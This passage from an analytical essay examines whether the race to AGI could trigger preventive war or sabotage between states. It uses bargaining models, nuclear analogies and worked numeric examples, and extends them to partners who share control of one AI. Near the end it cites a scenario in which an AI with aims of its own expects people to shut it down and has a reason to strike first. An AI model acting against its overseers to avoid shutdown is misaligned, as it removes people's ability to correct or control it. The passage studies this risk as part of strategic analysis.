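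In the bargaining models' terms, Fearon expects AGI to cause only a small drop in a nuclear state's ability to protect its vital interests. But he thinks AGI could help a state take less important territory, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. His argument is a reason to doubt that AGI would threaten a nuclear state's survival, but it allows for smaller losses that could still cause a crisis.

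*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes nearly the opposite assumption. It compares getting AGI first with launching a nuclear first strike. In the nuclear case, a strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the other side's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 0.5 and I is 1, raising D from 10 to 100 raises the required prize from 12 to 102. In the AGI race, the model has no retaliation, because whoever gets AGI first dominates the other side completely. Holding back then does nothing to make a catastrophe less likely.

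This conclusion depends on the assumption of complete domination, which Fearon rejects. The model also describes a race to build AGI, but a state that bombed its rival's data centers before either had AGI would still face retaliation with existing weapons.

But leaders may not share Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can do. In 2003, for example, the United States attacked Iraq over a weapons program that did not exist. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential if its rival is already insecure. He concedes that governments have less influence over beliefs about AGI than AI companies, which benefit from optimism about their products.

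Clark sees a dilemma, because officials who understand how powerful AGI might be can prepare for it but also have more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. They point out that this complacency makes preventive war less likely but may lead states to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. They would expect leaders to be much more willing to risk war if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

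China's leaders may also draw different conclusions from the same facts. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China will follow American progress closely and that American companies probably can't keep their work secret from it. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If so, they could watch the American lead grow without seeing China as a declining party.

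### The case for expecting sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places this view at one extreme of the debate about preventive conflict and Burdette's work at the other.

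The two sides may disagree less than this suggests, because sabotage is much easier to carry out than a war. Mueller lists possible methods, including missile strikes, cyberattacks and the killing of researchers. He points out that a low chance of success deters an attacker only if the attacker would lose a lot by trying. An attack with a 5 percent chance of averting a loss of 100 is worth trying if the attacker would lose 1 by attempting it, but not if the attacker would lose 50. Threats of retaliation also work badly against an attacker who expects to remain anonymous.

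The nuclear record roughly fits this distinction, since states have targeted scientists in more nuclear programs than they have bombed outside an existing war. This suggests that sabotage of AI projects is more likely than open attacks on them, though sabotage could escalate if the victim found out who was responsible.

Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is more pessimistic because of the commitment problem. He thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Other states could not punish it for breaking a treaty, so its promise to share the benefits would depend entirely on its goodwill. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, and Patell and Guest cite their work on the danger of preventive conflict.

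Delaney's estimate is a personal judgment, and Fearon's essay is a good argument against it. If nuclear deterrence survives, other states could still punish a country that has superintelligence. Delaney's reasoning about promises would apply in full only if deterrence did not survive.

Game models have also produced pessimistic results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the two end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is similar to Tingley's finding that a longer future can encourage attacks. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds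 growing dangers to both countries, such as misuse or AI with the wrong goals. Because Root chose the payoffs, the model can illustrate how sabotage might arise but can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

A state that comes second may also lose less than these arguments assume. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which the second country still gains from adopting AGI after its rival has developed it. A larger gain gives that country less reason to attack. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then put the technology to better use. In that case, China would want to steal American research, and sabotaging it would be counterproductive.

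Other proposals try to make attacks less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack and to develop defenses against new AI-enabled weapons. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also favors resilience, combined with restraint and reassurance, over threats of preventive war. Spreading work across several protected data centers, for example, lowers an attacker's chance of success without threatening anyone. But it also leaves rivals less able to stop a project that really is dangerous, and Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat that rivals will do so.

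### Promises of restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that the penalty for breaking a promise may become too small to matter once AI has made the country that gave it much richer and stronger. Suppose a country agrees to forfeit a deposit worth 1 percent of its yearly output if it breaks its word. If AI then makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit will be worth only 0.1 percent of its yearly output.

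Changing intentions are another obstacle. New leaders may not share their predecessors' aims, and the same leaders may want more once they can easily take it. Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be difficult if rivals were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power.

Rivals are unlikely to be that certain, which makes the task easier. Suppose a rival sees a 50 percent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would use it against the rival. The rival would put the overall danger at 10 percent. Reassurance that cut the chance of hostile use from 40 to 20 percent would halve the danger to 5 percent. That might be enough to prevent an attack, though not by leaders who treat a 1 percent chance of catastrophe as a certainty.

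### Principals who share one AI

A principal is a person, company or state whose instructions or interests an AI is meant to serve. Several principals might share control of one powerful AI because none can afford to build it alone, or because each fears what another would do with sole control. There are no known data on what happens when such partners expect their relative power to change, so everything below about shared AI is inferred from bargaining models, laboratory games and the behavior of states.

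Suppose a company supplies 60 percent of the computing power for a shared AI but expects to supply only 20 percent in three years, because its partners are building larger data centers. As a declining party, it may fear that its partners will eventually demand new terms, and it has the most leverage now. By analogy with states, it has a reason to defect early, meaning to break or leave the agreement for its own advantage.

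Defection could take several forms. Withdrawing money or computing power is like leaving an alliance, because it weakens the project but the others may be able to replace what they lost. Taking a copy of the AI is less like anything in the historical record, because the others keep the original and the defector becomes independent without having to defeat anyone. Changing the AI's aims so that it serves only one principal is closest to conquest and fits the bargaining models best, because they assume that the winner takes everything.

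The table compares states with principals who share an AI. The entries for principals are inferences.

| | States | Principals sharing an AI | Likely effect on the risk of defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and speed of the shift | Usually small and slow, with exceptions such as a first nuclear weapon | Could be large within months if one partner gains much more computing power or access | Higher |
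| Cost of defecting | Often thousands of deaths | Perhaps a lawsuit, lost money or exclusion from the project | Higher |
| Visibility | Invasions are obvious, but weapons programs can be hidden | Withdrawal is obvious, but partners may miss a secret copy or a subtle change to the AI's aims | Higher for secret forms of defection |
| Chance of success | Often poor against a strong rival | High for a partner that can change or copy the AI alone, and low if others must approve | Depends on who has access |
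| Outside enforcement | Usually weak | Courts can enforce a contract if the partners are under the same law | Lower |

When copying the AI is hard to detect, a partner may take a copy because it expects to get away with it, and honest partners may act on a false suspicion that someone has. The second danger resembles the mistaken wars in Debs and Monteiro's model of hidden arming. Regular checks on who has used or copied the AI would reduce both risks, provided the suspected partner can't alter the records.

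The number of principals also matters. A principal that tried to take over a shared AI could face several partners at once, as a declining state does in Copeland's theory when there are several great powers. But more partners would not protect against secret copying, and could create more opportunities for it if each had full access.

### How cheap defection changes the result

The two-round test from the bargaining models shows how much the cost of defecting can matter. No deal can hold if 2pH − pL, minus the total costs of a conflict, is greater than 1, where pH is the declining principal's chance of gaining sole control of the AI now and pL is its chance later. If that chance is going to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, no deal can hold when the total costs are below 0.1.

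| Total costs | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9 | A deal can hold |
| 0.05 | 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 1.05 | No deal can hold |

The shift in power is the same in both rows, and the deal fails in the second only because a conflict would waste less. With these chances of winning, the deal fails whenever the total waste is below 0.1.

The Nanjing experiment supports this part of the theory, since players attacked far more often when they had little to lose by fighting. Wars between states are usually far more destructive than a broken partnership would be, so the low rate of war among declining states may not apply to principals who would lose little by defecting. The history of business partnerships might be a better guide, since business partners can also leave without violence.

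In the model, defection leads to an open contest for the whole prize, which doesn't describe secret copying well. A copied AI might be worth less than the original if the defector lacked the computing power to run it at scale, or far more than the defector's share if it allowed the defector to act alone. The test therefore can't give a rate of defection for shared AI, but it identifies what to estimate.

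### Making a shared arrangement hold

The principals could make it harder for anyone to take control by requiring everyone's approval to change the AI's aims. Suppose this lowered the declining principal's chance of taking over now from 0.8 to 0.7 and its rising partner's chance of doing so later from 0.5 to 0.4. The declining principal's later chance of keeping control would then be 0.6. Even with total costs of 0.05, the test would give 1.4 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.75, well below the level at which deals fail. The rule reduces both the temptation to defect now and the fear of what the other partner will do later.

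Partners who share an AI could adapt some of the measures that Patell and Guest discuss for states. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI should behave. Partners could similarly instruct their AI to refuse orders that would give one of them sole control. This would help only if they could check that the AI would obey, and a partner able to retrain it could remove the instruction.

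The AI might also have aims of its own. Rendall and colleagues describe a possible conflict in which people fear that an AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side could have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. A principal that fears the AI itself might then want to shut down or take control of an AI it shares with partners, who might misread this as an attempt to cheat them.

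The rising party could also buy out the declining one. In the two-round model, it can't offer more than the entire first-round prize, but a company can borrow. In the example where bargaining fails, if the two sides split the costs equally, the declining principal gets 1.575 on average from defecting and at most 1.525 from a deal. Its partner could close the gap by paying just over 0.05 more, and would still gain by paying up to 0.10. The declining principal would have to give up its access in return, and keeping a secret copy would undermine the bargain.

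Principals under the same law can make binding contracts, which is the strongest reason to expect less defection among them than among states. A court could order a partner to keep the agreed terms or make it pay for breaking them, providing the enforcement that states lack in Fearon's account of war.

Suppose a court would fine a defector 0.1 and the other side could prove a breach half the time. Either side would then expect to lose 0.05 by defecting. This expected penalty counts twice in the test, because it deters the declining principal now and makes its partner's promises more believable. The result falls from 1.05 to 0.95, and a deal can hold. If the other side could prove a breach only one time in ten, the expected penalty would be 0.01, the result would be 1.03, and the deal would still fail.

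Enforceable contracts don't guarantee agreement, since players in Nanjing often attacked even when promises were binding. A fine may look trivial to a partner that expects a powerful AI to make it very rich. A court may act too slowly to reverse a takeover, and partners in different countries may not have a court they both trust. Governments that share an AI would face much the same commitment problem as other states.
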